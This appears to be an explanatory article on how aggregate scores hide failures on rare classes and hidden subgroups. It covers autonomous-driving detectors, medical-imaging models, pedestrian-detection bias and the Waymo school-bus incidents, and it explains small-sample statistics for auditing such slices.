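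### How researchers raised the rare-class scores

Lidar measures where things are but records only a few points on a small object. Ma and colleagues remark that even people struggle to pick out a stroller in lidar data. Cameras capture colour and texture, which make objects easier to recognise, but distance is hard to judge from a single image. The improvements so far come mostly from using camera images to identify objects and lidar to locate them.

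Peri and colleagues first tried running a lidar detector and a camera detector separately and keeping only the lidar detections that had a camera detection nearby. This filter raised CenterPoint's AP on strollers from 8.7 to 31.6. It raised AP on children only from 0.1 to 5.3, because it can delete a mislabeled detection but can't correct its label.

Ma and colleagues' later system, which they call late fusion, does correct labels. It works in four steps:

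1. A lidar detector (CenterPoint) proposes 3D boxes, and a camera detector (Co-DINO) separately draws flat boxes on the image.
2. The software projects each 3D box onto the image and matches it to a camera box if the two overlap enough.
3. If a matched pair disagrees about the class, the system takes the position from the lidar and the label and confidence from the camera. If they agree, it combines their confidences.
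4. It discards camera boxes that have no lidar match, and multiplies the confidence of unmatched lidar boxes by 0.4.

The rule for combining confidences treats the two sensors as independent witnesses. For class c,

combined score ∝ P(c given the camera) × P(c given the lidar) ÷ P(c)

where P(c) stands for how common the class is. Dividing by it avoids counting that background knowledge twice. The two confidences have to be on comparable scales first, so the system rescales them class by class.

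| Version of the system | All 18 classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint alone | 39.2 | 3.5 |
| Also trained on broader labels (a child is also a "pedestrian" and an "object") | 40.4 | 4.3 |
| Camera detector added | 48.1 | 16.9 |
| Camera detector trained on more images | 52.6 | 23.5 |
| Confidences rescaled | 54.9 | 27.1 |
| Confidences combined by the rule above | 57.0 | 29.2 |

In the last two steps, Ma and colleagues chose the rescaling and the values of P(c) to maximise each class's AP on a validation set, and they also report their results on the nuScenes validation set. If these are the same scenes, part of the final 5.7-point gain on rare classes may come from overfitting to the few children and strollers in them.

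*FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reached 27.6 on rare classes by using two models trained outside driving. OWLv2, which was trained on more than 10 billion image-text pairs, finds objects in images from a text description. Metric3Dv2 estimates the distance of every pixel. FOMO-3D uses these distances and lidar data to turn OWLv2's 2D boxes into 3D proposals, adds proposals from a lidar detector, and refines them all using camera and lidar data. Its AP on children is 29.8, compared with 8.8 for an earlier version of late fusion.

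To find out where the gain came from, Yang and colleagues replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained on ordinary driving images, which contain few examples of the rare classes. The rare-class score fell from 27.6 to 12.2, while the common-class score barely changed, from 79.9 to 80.1. The gain on rare classes therefore came mostly from OWLv2's outside training data, which did not improve the common-class score.

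Neither system is fast enough for use in a car. Yang and colleagues say that FOMO-3D does not run in real time and suits jobs such as labelling recorded data. Even with its two detectors running in parallel on a research graphics card, late fusion takes 360 milliseconds per frame, or fewer than three frames a second.

Another approach is to create synthetic examples of rare objects, because real ones are slow to collect. nuScenes contains 26 police cars and 27,701 ordinary cars, and Liu and colleagues estimate that recording as many police cars as ordinary cars might take 15,000 hours of driving. *VERIA* (2026) inserts synthetic rare objects into camera images, creates matching lidar points, and checks that each result is plausible. It improved rare-class detection on nuScenes and on Lyft, another driving dataset.

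One experiment used ten training examples each of police cars, strollers, pushable-pullable objects and bicycle racks. Retraining the whole network brought these four new classes to a mean score of 12.8 but cut the mean for the ten standard classes from 73.3 to 51.4. Freezing the network and training only new output branches kept the standard classes at 70.8, but the new classes reached only 6.7.

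### Missed, mislabelled or buried in false alarms

A detector can have an AP near zero on children because it doesn't detect them, because it detects them but labels them as adults, or because it labels so many other things as children that few of its "child" labels are correct. The first failure is much worse on a road than the other two. CMT's AP of 4.7 on children therefore doesn't mean that it detects about 5% of them.

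False alarms alone can reduce a detector's score to zero under the nuScenes cut-off at 10% precision, even if it finds every stroller, when it reports ten false strollers for each real one. CenterPoint had a similar problem. The filter that raised its stroller AP from 8.7 to 31.6 only deletes detections, so it cannot have found any more strollers.

When Ma and colleagues ignored which type of pedestrian a detector had named, recall for all pedestrians was 91.2% for CMT and 95.5% for CenterPoint. These figures are consistent with the detectors seeing most children but labelling them as adults, though they are weak evidence by themselves because almost all the pedestrians were adults. If every person counted equally, missing all 19 children would lower recall by about one percentage point.

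Better evidence comes from a test that Ma and colleagues ran to see how much a stronger camera detector could help. They replaced the camera detector's output with the human annotators' boxes and labels, and the rare-class score rose from 29.2 to 73.6. Late fusion can only relabel and re-rank the 3D boxes that the lidar detector proposes. Since AP can't exceed recall, the lidar detector must have been placing boxes on roughly three-quarters of rare objects or more, averaged over the six classes, but it mostly failed to classify them correctly.

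For detections within two metres of a real object, Peri and colleagues tabulated the object's true class against the predicted one. Within each broad group, detectors most often confused rare classes with the dominant one: adults among pedestrians, cars among vehicles, and barriers among movable objects. Some of these confusions may not be real errors. A parent pushing a stroller is well within two metres of it, so a correct "adult" box on the parent could be counted as a wrong label for the stroller.

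Many children and strollers therefore do get a box, even though AP for these classes is near zero. It is less certain that a car would act on those boxes, because these recall figures count boxes at any confidence and CenterPoint outputs a nearly unlimited number of them. Boxes with very low confidence would fall below a real system's operating threshold.

Late fusion can also cause a system to miss an object that one of its detectors found. Ma and colleagues show two failure cases in which the camera detector found heavily occluded cars that the lidar detector missed, and the fusion step discarded the camera's boxes.

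### A score that forgives some wrong labels

Peri and colleagues argued that calling a child an adult is a smaller error than not detecting the child, and that the score should reflect this. They therefore proposed hierarchical AP, which arranges the classes in a tree. "Child" and "adult" are siblings under "pedestrian", and "pedestrian" and "vehicle" both sit under "object". The software then computes the AP for children at three levels of leniency:

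- At level 0, which is ordinary AP, a "child" box on anything but a child is a false alarm.
- At level 1, the software ignores "child" boxes that land on a sibling class, such as an adult.
- At level 2, it ignores "child" boxes that land on any labelled object, so only those on empty background still count as false alarms.

For the class "child", hierarchical AP at level 1 ignores adults labeled "child" but still counts children labeled "adult" as missed. Suppose a detector puts a box on all of 100 children but labels 30 of them "child" and 70 "adult". It also labels 60 adults "child". Ordinary precision for children is 30 ÷ 90 = 0.33, and recall is 0.30. At level 1, the 60 adults are excluded and precision rises to 1, but recall stays at 0.30 because a box labeled "adult" doesn't count as a detection of a child. An otherwise identical detector that put no box on those 70 children would get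 the same score. Hierarchical AP was motivated by the difference between mislabeling an object and missing it, but it can't separate these errors, at least for the class "child".

It is useful for diagnosing false alarms. The table gives the AP on children at each level.

| Detector | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| TransFusion | 3.1 | 14.4 | 15.2 |
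| CMT | 4.7 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Late fusion | 32.1 | 44.7 | 44.9 |

Much of TransFusion's error on children came from labelling adults as children. For CMT, that mistake explains only about three points, so most of its failure on children must come from labelling them as something else, missing them, or placing "child" boxes where there was no object. Recall on children alone, counting a child as found whatever label its box had, would show how many CMT missed, but Ma and colleagues report recall only for the three broad groups and their total.

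### When the wrong label matters

The harm from a wrong label depends on how the car uses the label. In emergency braking there may be none, because a child labelled "adult" is still a person-sized obstacle in a known place, and the car should stop for either. Peri and colleagues similarly concede that, because an adult is usually pushing a stroller, someone could argue that detecting the adult is enough, though this fails if the stroller is standing alone.

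The label matters more when the car has to predict what will happen next or follow a rule specific to the class. A planner designed to slow down earlier near children, because they may run into the road, can't do so if the detector labels a child as an adult. A car that labels an ambulance "truck" would still try to avoid hitting it but wouldn't make way for it. Liu and colleagues' reasons for detecting rare classes include emergency vehicles and the poor ability of strollers and wheelchairs to get out of the way. Police officers may be the clearest case, because a car that mistakes an officer directing traffic for a passer-by has no basis for following the officer's signals. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the lidar detector labelled an officer as an adult, the camera detector labelled the officer as a construction worker, and the fused system used the camera's label.

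None of these studies measured the effect on driving. Peri and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. Ma and colleagues add that detection scores "do not fully reflect the end-to-end performance of autonomous vehicles". That performance also depends on tracking objects over time, forecasting their movements and planning a route. A later stage could compensate for a weak detector, for instance by keeping the car further from any unidentified moving object, or worsen the error by relying on a wrong label with a high confidence score.

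### Argoverse 2, Zenseact and a highway dataset

The same gap appears in other driving datasets, though its size varies. Two of the best-known datasets, KITTI and Waymo's, can't show it because, according to Ma and colleagues, they annotate only three common classes. Argoverse 2 has 26 classes. On Argoverse 2 objects up to 50 metres away, CenterPoint scores 77.4 on common classes and 30.2 on rare ones. CCF scores 81.8 and 37.6, and late fusion raises the rare-class score to 45.3.

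These rare-class scores are far higher than on nuScenes, where CenterPoint scores 3.5, even though Argoverse 2 is more imbalanced. Its most common class has 2,500 times as many labels as its least common, compared with 1,670 times in nuScenes. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher scores to Argoverse 2 having more examples of each rare class. This suggests that a detector does poorly on strollers because it has few examples to learn from, not because cars far outnumber them.

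Training choices also affect scores on rare classes. The Argoverse 2 paper reported only 14.1 for CenterPoint on these classes. Peri and colleagues got 30.2 with the same design by combining successive lidar scans more carefully and showing the detector rare classes more often.

Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues (2023) tested the CenterPoint detector on a wide range of classes in the *Zenseact Open Dataset*, which contains 100,000 annotated scenes from 14 European countries. It detected cars consistently, but nearly half the classes had an AP under 10. Rarity is only part of the reason, because the detector also struggled with distant objects. The evaluation included objects up to 250 metres away, five times the range used for Argoverse 2.

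Which classes are rare also depends on where the car drives. Yang and colleagues tested FOMO-3D on a private dataset recorded mostly on US highways, where people and cyclists are rare. A lidar-only detector had an AP of 86.7 for vehicles and 58.4 for people. FOMO-3D raised the AP for people to 68.7.

The Zenseact data also include a traffic-sign classification task, which shows how the choice of average affects a result. Alibeigi and colleagues trained a simple classifier and left out sign types with fewer than ten validation examples. Its F1 score was 95.4 when pooled over all signs and 78.5 when averaged over sign types. Accuracy was 93.4% on the ten most common types and 65.4% on the ten least common of those included.

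## Failures inside a class that its score does not show

If a benchmark published AP for every class, readers could see that a detector is bad at finding strollers, but not that it is good at finding nearby bicycles and bad at finding distant ones, because a single AP covers all the bicycles in the test images. Each bicycle counts equally in that score, so it works much like a pooled average and depends largely on the most common kinds of bicycle.

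A class is a slice of the test data that matches a label the detector has to output. Other slices divide the objects within a class by something that the detector does not report:

- who a person is, such as a child or someone with darker skin
- the conditions, such as night, rain, distance or an obstacle that hides part of the object
- the place, such as a particular city or hospital
- the situation, such as a school bus that has stopped to let children off

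Slices of a class, such as children among pedestrians, are harder to score than whole classes. A false alarm is a "pedestrian" box with no real pedestrian in it. It has no age or skin tone, so there is no way to tell whether it should lower the precision for children or for adults. Most studies therefore report the miss rate, the share of real objects that the detector fails to find (1 − recall).

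### Distance and visibility on nuScenes

Distance is an exception, because a false alarm also has a position. Ma and colleagues split the objects in each nuScenes class at 30 metres from the car. The table gives AP for their late-fusion system.

| Class | All distances | Within 30 m | Beyond 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89.2 | 90.2 | 63.9 |
| Car | 88.5 | 93.5 | 71.4 |
| Motorcycle | 80.7 | 85.3 | 49.2 |
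| Bicycle | 77.3 | 81.3 | 26.5 |
| Construction worker | 63.9 | 65.6 | 15.8 |
| Pushable-pullable | 57.2 | 59.7 | 4.8 |
| Stroller | 45.4 | 42.0 | 40.5 |
| Child | 32.1 | 37.0 | 1.5 |

Beyond 30 metres, the system is much worse at detecting bicycles than motorcycles, although its score in the first column is only slightly lower for bicycles. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in about two seconds, so a detector that recognises cyclists reliably only within that distance leaves little time to brake.

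In the stroller row, the AP for all distances is higher than the AP for either distance range. This is possible because AP, unlike recall, is not a weighted average of the APs of its slices. Readers can't calculate one from the other, so they need a published breakdown.

The ranking of two detectors can also reverse with distance. CMT beats CenterPoint by 44.4 to 40.4 over the full range, but Ma and colleagues found that CenterPoint leads by 45.5 to 42.0 on objects within ten metres of the car.

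CenterPoint's recall was 96.2% for objects at least 80% visible and 84.1% for those less than 40% visible, so it missed the mostly hidden ones about four times as often. Late fusion, which only relabels and re-ranks the lidar detector's boxes, had slightly lower recall than CenterPoint and CMT at every level of visibility, despite its much higher mAP.

### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

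In medicine, a class score may hide failures on the patients in most danger. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised groups of cases within a class that can affect how well a model performs.

Their main example is a model that checks chest X-rays for 14 conditions. Its area under the ROC curve for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) was 0.87, close to the published result for the same method. On this measure, random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

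A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly use to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so treatment had already begun. The model scored 0.94 on those cases and 0.77 on the rest, and its precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without one. It had probably learned to recognise the drain as well as the disease. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

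Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a model that detected hip fractures, and had a radiologist sort 643 fractures by location and appearance. The model missed 1.9% of all fractures but 10.0% of the subtle ones, though the subtle group contained only 38 cases.

A common slice can also be the weak one. A third model classified X-rays of bones and joints as normal or abnormal, and scored 0.91 overall. It scored 0.98 on cases with surgical hardware, which made up 11% of the data, and 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. The likely cause was poor labelling, because the dataset's labels marked only 60% of the joint-disease cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this gap would harm patients, since joint disease is rarely urgent. A low score on a slice is a reason to check how the errors would affect the people in it, and sometimes the effect is small.

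### From *Gender Shades* to pedestrian detectors

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that predicts a person's gender from a photograph. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) reports that the software was much less accurate on women with darker skin than on other groups. Combining gender with skin type was important because separate figures for each can understate such a failure. Suppose that darker-skinned women, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned men are equally large groups, and that the software is wrong about 33% of darker-skinned women and 1% of everyone else. The overall error rate is 9%. The rate for all women is 17%, as is the rate for all darker-skinned people, which is about half the rate for darker-skinned women.

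Wilson and colleagues mention one of the later face recognition tests, in which the American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's system wrongly matched several darker-skinned members of Congress to police mugshots. They applied the skin scale from *Gender Shades* to pedestrians in BDD100K, a large set of American driving images, and tested eight detectors trained on COCO.

| Matching rule | AP, lighter skin | AP, darker skin |
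|---|---|---|
| IoU 0.50 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| IoU 0.75 | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| Average over ten thresholds | 59.2 | 54.6 |

The 11-point gap at IoU 0.75 almost disappears at 0.50, so most of the difference lies in how tightly the boxes fit. The results are therefore weak evidence that the detectors miss darker-skinned people more often. The test images contained only 100 darker-skinned people, and Wilson and colleagues estimate that an AP based on so few could be off by 17 points. All eight detectors showed the gap at 0.75, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they were all tested on the same 100 people. However, the gap persisted on the larger set of training images, and also when Wilson and colleagues removed partly hidden pedestrians.

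In a later, larger study, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets, using an IoU threshold of 0.5 to count a pedestrian as found. The table gives the average miss rates.

| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Male | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Female | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
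| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Age made by far the largest difference. Over all images, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The overall miss rate conceals this because only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with an age label were children:

overall miss rate = 0.971 × 23.8% + 0.029 × 43.9% = 24.3%

That is only about half a point above the rate for adults. Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children look smaller, and small objects are hard to detect. The night figure for children is less certain than the day figure because it is based on about 70 children.

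Better detectors reduced the miss rate for children, but by less than for adults. CSP missed 37.7% of adults and 50.4% of children, while Cascade R-CNN missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children. Switching from CSP to Cascade R-CNN would remove 86% of the misses among adults but only 47% of those among children.

The gender gap in missed detections was negligible by day but 3.4 points at night, when six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men. A single figure covering both day and night would have hidden the nighttime gap.

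Li and colleagues found an average skin-tone gap of 0.4 points, with lighter-skinned people missed slightly more often. This is compatible with the 2019 result, because both studies found almost no difference at IoU 0.5, and Li and colleagues did not test the stricter threshold. Their average combines detectors with opposite gaps. RetinaNet missed 8.3% of lighter-skinned and 4.4% of darker-skinned pedestrians, while CSP missed 61.4% and 64.8%. Three of the four general-purpose detectors did significantly worse on lighter skin, and none of the four specialised pedestrian detectors showed a significant gap.

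The most recent of these studies, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), looked at posture instead of identity. It tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors did worse on people whose legs were together, whose elbows were straight, or who were side-on to the camera. The side view matters most for safety because it usually means the person is crossing the road. Three-quarters of the pedestrians had straight elbows, so this is another weak slice that isn't rare.

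The miss rate also depended on which part of the body was hidden. For the detector ALFNet, at a confidence threshold of 0.5, it was 22 points higher when the left hip was hidden, but only 4 points higher when the left eye was. A parked car hides hips and legs, so a single figure for "partly hidden pedestrians" may be a poor measure of how often a detector misses people who step out from behind one. In this study the detector with the lowest overall miss rate, Cascade R-CNN, also had the smallest gaps.

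Slices can also hide failures. *Gender Shades* and Wilson and colleagues used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types, and the pedestrian study reduced it to two groups. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) found that people with unusual skin tones were at risk of lower accuracy even when they belonged to the majority skin type. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) compared two ways of measuring skin tone in photographs of faces and concluded that the more widely used one may overlook gaps that affect darker-skinned people. Only about 2% of the faces in its data had dark skin. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar shortage in every face dataset it audited, including those built for fairness tests.

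### How researchers find unlabelled slices

The surest method is to decide on the slices in advance and have people label them. This is slow and covers only the slices somebody thought of. It can also restrict a test to easy cases. Wilson and colleagues found that annotators could not judge skin tone consistently in small images, so they kept only pedestrians whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. Li and colleagues left out people less than 50 pixels tall or substantially hidden. Their miss rates therefore don't cover distant and obstructed pedestrians, who are among the hardest to detect.

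Software can sometimes derive new labels from existing ones. Khoshkdahan and colleagues derived theirs from the positions of hips, knees and ankles, which annotators had already marked. For instance, they classed a pedestrian with a knee bent by more than 12 degrees as having legs that were not together, which roughly corresponds to walking. This let them study nearly 200,000 people, about ten times as many as Li and colleagues had labelled by hand.

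Stored information about each case, such as a patient's age or the hospital's name, takes even less work to use, and slicing by it is standard practice in medical imaging. However, this method can miss failures tied to anything nobody recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives the example of features of the image signal that do not appear in clinical records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have.

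An expert can instead look through the model's errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with chest drains. This doesn't require a list of slices, but the expert has to notice the pattern. If a group has very few cases, there may be too few errors to see a pattern, even if the model fails on all of them.

Automatic slice discovery tries to reduce that dependence by searching for groups of similar cases with many errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version:

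1. They took all the test cases in one class, and for each case extracted the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final answer.
2. A standard clustering method, k-means, sorted the cases into two, three, four or five groups with similar numbers.
3. For each of these four groupings, they compared error rates among the clusters with more than 100 cases and picked the two that differed most.
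4. Of the resulting pairs, they kept the one whose clusters lay furthest apart, for a person to inspect.

They tested it on slices they had already found by hand. It worked well for collapsed lungs, where 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had a chest drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. It failed on the bone and joint X-rays. Surgical hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and joint disease in 12% and 8%, so an inspector would have had little reason to suspect either slice. The method found one of the three slices they checked, though they had tuned it only roughly.

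The 2026 chest X-ray paper on signal features gives one reason even better clustering may miss some failures. Training teaches a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task, such as differences between scanners. If the network has discarded that information, cases from a problematic scanner will not form a cluster in its internal numbers, though the scanner may still affect its accuracy. Clustering can therefore suggest slices to check, but a search that finds no failing slices is weak evidence that the class has none.

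### Waymo and stopped school buses

Some slices become apparent only after a system is in use. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to remain stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to do this, although the company's overall safety figures were very good.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in October after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), an unsupervised Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The regulator thought similar incidents had very likely occurred, because Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week.

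Waymo gave its explanation in a recall notice that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how they predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions. On this account, the software had correctly identified the need to stop and then wrongly moved the car, so a detection score for buses would not have revealed the fault.

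At two million miles a week, 12 citations amount to about one per 1.2 million miles. This rate makes the violations look rare because most of those miles involved no stopped school bus. Dividing the violations by the number of times a car encountered one would be more useful, but the recall notice doesn't give that number.

Waymo's headline figure at the time was that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Hart, *Waymo’s robotaxis are under investigation for passing stopped school buses*). If the comparison is fair, it shows a large benefit, since injuries are the harm people most want to prevent. The bus incidents do not contradict the figure, but it counts only crashes that injure someone, so no number of illegal passes without a collision can change it. Cumulative figures are also slow to show a new fault because they include miles driven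 by earlier software. Waymo's first 100 million miles all came before the August release.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes the company's chief safety officer as confident that it is also safer than human drivers around school buses in particular. One incident shows that human drivers set a low standard. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, says that five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

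That incident came two months after Waymo finished updating its cars. Waymo had called the update sufficient and had refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. The regulator found that most of the incidents happened after the update, according to Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March.

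## How few examples limit a per-class score

Dividing a class into slices exposes failures that the class score hides, but each slice has fewer examples. Rare classes have few examples even before slicing, which makes them hard to measure as well as hard to learn. With so few cases, a model can get every one right and still have a high failure rate, and the worst score among many slices may be due to bad luck.

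### What a flawless result proves

Suppose a detector finds all 25 wheelchair users in a test. If it misses a share p of wheelchair users in the long run, and the cases are independent, the chance of 25 successes in a row is (1 − p)^25. With a true miss rate of 5%, that chance is 28%, so a flawless result would be no surprise. The usual 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a flawless result would have only a 5% chance:

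(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 25 clean trials, the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 11%, and getting it below 1% takes 299 clean trials. If one trial fails, it takes 473 trials in total.

| Test in which the detector finds every object | Objects | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
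| Average rare class in LVIS | about 4 | 53% |
| Children in the nuScenes validation scenes | 19 | 15% |
| Average common class in LVIS | about 28 | 10% |
| Slice with 100 objects | 100 | 3.0% |
| Slice with 300 objects | 300 | 1.0% |
| Average frequent class in LVIS | 569 | 0.5% |

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the exact limit for small medical trials and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because nobody in the trial was harmed. Drug-safety specialists use the 3/n rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for age or gender subgroups.

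The n in the rule is the number of independent cases, which can be far smaller than the number of labelled boxes. A child who stays in view for several seconds appears in many frames. If each of the 19 nuScenes children had 20 boxes, the test would contain 380 boxes, and 3/n would give a limit of 0.8%. But a detector that recognises a child in one frame will probably recognise the same child in the next. If it always succeeds or always fails on a given child, the test has only 19 independent cases and the limit is 15%.

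### Error bars for small slices

Once a slice has some failures, testers need a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in, say, 95% of repeated tests. The standard formula is

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ n)

The normal-approximation 95% confidence interval is unreliable for small slices of the data. For 24 successes in 25 trials, it runs from 88% to 104%, and for 25 out of 25 it has no width, as if the detector could never fail.

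*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured the problem by simulating 80,000 small tests of language models whose true accuracy was set in advance. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the test results, also fell short of 95%. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100% and keeps a sensible width after a perfect score.

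| Successes in 25 trials | Score | Standard 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 87% to 100% |
| 24 | 96% | 88% to 104% | 80% to 99% |
| 21 | 84% | 70% to 98% | 65% to 94% |

Slices of this size are common. In the diabetes data that *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) examines, almost half the groups have fewer than 25 people.

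Judging a slice by the lower end of its interval also encourages developers to collect more data, because the lower end rises as correct results accumulate. Using the raw score discourages this, because more cases can lower a score of 100% on five cases but can't raise it. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) found in experiments that measures based on hypothesis tests encouraged collecting more data.

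### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Suppose a system has 20 slices, is exactly 95% reliable on every one of them, and gets 25 test cases in each. A slice scores 84% or lower if it has at least four failures:

chance for one slice = 3.4%

chance for at least one of 20 slices = 1 − (1 − 0.034)^20 = 50%

The worst slice therefore scores 84% or lower in about half of such tests. Five or six of the other slices typically score 100%, so a reader would see a gap of 16 points or more between equally reliable slices. The Wilson interval for a score of 84% runs from 65% to 94%, which excludes the true value, because the formula does not account for the slice being chosen because it scored lowest.

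The exaggeration shrinks as slices get larger. With 250 cases in each slice, the worst of the 20 would typically score about 92%. The exaggeration grows with the number of slices. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image datasets for testing robustness, makes the general point that adding groups can only lower the expected score of the worst one.

Other measures of unevenness have the same bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated six of them, including the gap between the best and worst groups, and every one overstated the true differences. For the variance between groups they give the size of the error:

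expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example with 20 slices, the true variance is zero and the sampling variance is 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 25 = 0.0019, or a standard deviation of 4.4 points between identical slices. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance from the observed variance removes the bias. Lum and colleagues applied a version of this correction to a model that predicts income from census records. The share of high earners the model identified seemed to differ clearly by race and by age before the correction, but afterward they could no longer rule out that the share was the same across groups.

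A low minimum is still a good reason to investigate. The simplest check is to test the worst slice again on new cases. If the low score was due only to chance, the new score will on average return to 95%, but if the weakness is real, the score will stay low.

### Correcting for many comparisons

When a retest is impossible, testers can widen the intervals to allow for the number of slices. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the slices. With 20 slices, each gets a 99.75% interval. For a score of 21 out of 25, the Wilson interval then runs from 54% to 96%, which includes the true 95%. The correction also increases the number of failure-free trials needed to show that all 20 slices have failure rates below 1%, from 299 per slice to 597, or almost 12,000 in total.

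Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that the right correction depends on the purpose of the audit:

- An auditor who certifies slices as acceptable needs bounds that are all correct at once. Cherian and Candès resample the test data many times, record the largest error across all slices each time, and set the margins to cover 95% of those largest errors. This also works for overlapping slices, such as women, older people and older women.
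- An auditor who flags slices for investigation can accept some false alarms. Here they limit the expected share of flags that are wrong, known as the false discovery rate.

They consider a false certificate more serious than a false flag. To illustrate flagging, they examined COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged the groups whose rate of false "high-risk" labels exceeded the average by more than five percentage points, and limited the expected share of wrong flags to 10%.

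Even this milder correction makes real failures easier to overlook. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is a common way to control the false discovery rate, and *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines it with several tests in simulations of 26 small groups. With 20 slices and a 10% limit on wrong flags, a slice that stands out alone is flagged only if chance would produce a result that bad at most 0.5% of the time. With 25 cases per slice and a required reliability of 95%, that means six failures. A slice that truly fails 20% of the time has six or more failures in only 38% of tests. Lowering the threshold to four failures would raise that figure to 77%, but half of all tests of a sound system would then raise a false alarm, and no other threshold avoids both errors with 25 cases per slice.

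### How AP changes with the size of the test set

Missing a single object can greatly lower the score for the average rare class in LVIS. If a class has four objects, missing one caps its AP at 0.75. *LVIS* explains that the challenge server returns only the overall AP, partly because rare-class scores are unstable and partly to keep secret which classes are in the test set. It adds that an average over many classes is much more stable than its parts. If chance moved each of 337 rare-class scores by 30 points in either direction, independently of the others, their mean would typically move by only 30 ÷ √337 = 1.6 points. A small test can therefore measure the average more reliably than the per-class scores, even though the average can hide a failing class.

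On small test sets, AP is too high on average as well as noisy, and a plain miss rate does not have this upward bias. The LVIS team tested one fixed detector, which outlines objects instead of drawing boxes around them, on random subsets of the same test images.

| Test images | All classes | Rare | Common | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 24.8 | 11.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 |
| 10,000 | 22.1 | 10.5 | 22.9 | 29.2 |
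| 15,000 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 21.7 | 28.9 |
| 20,000 | 18.4 | 8.8 | 18.7 | 27.2 |

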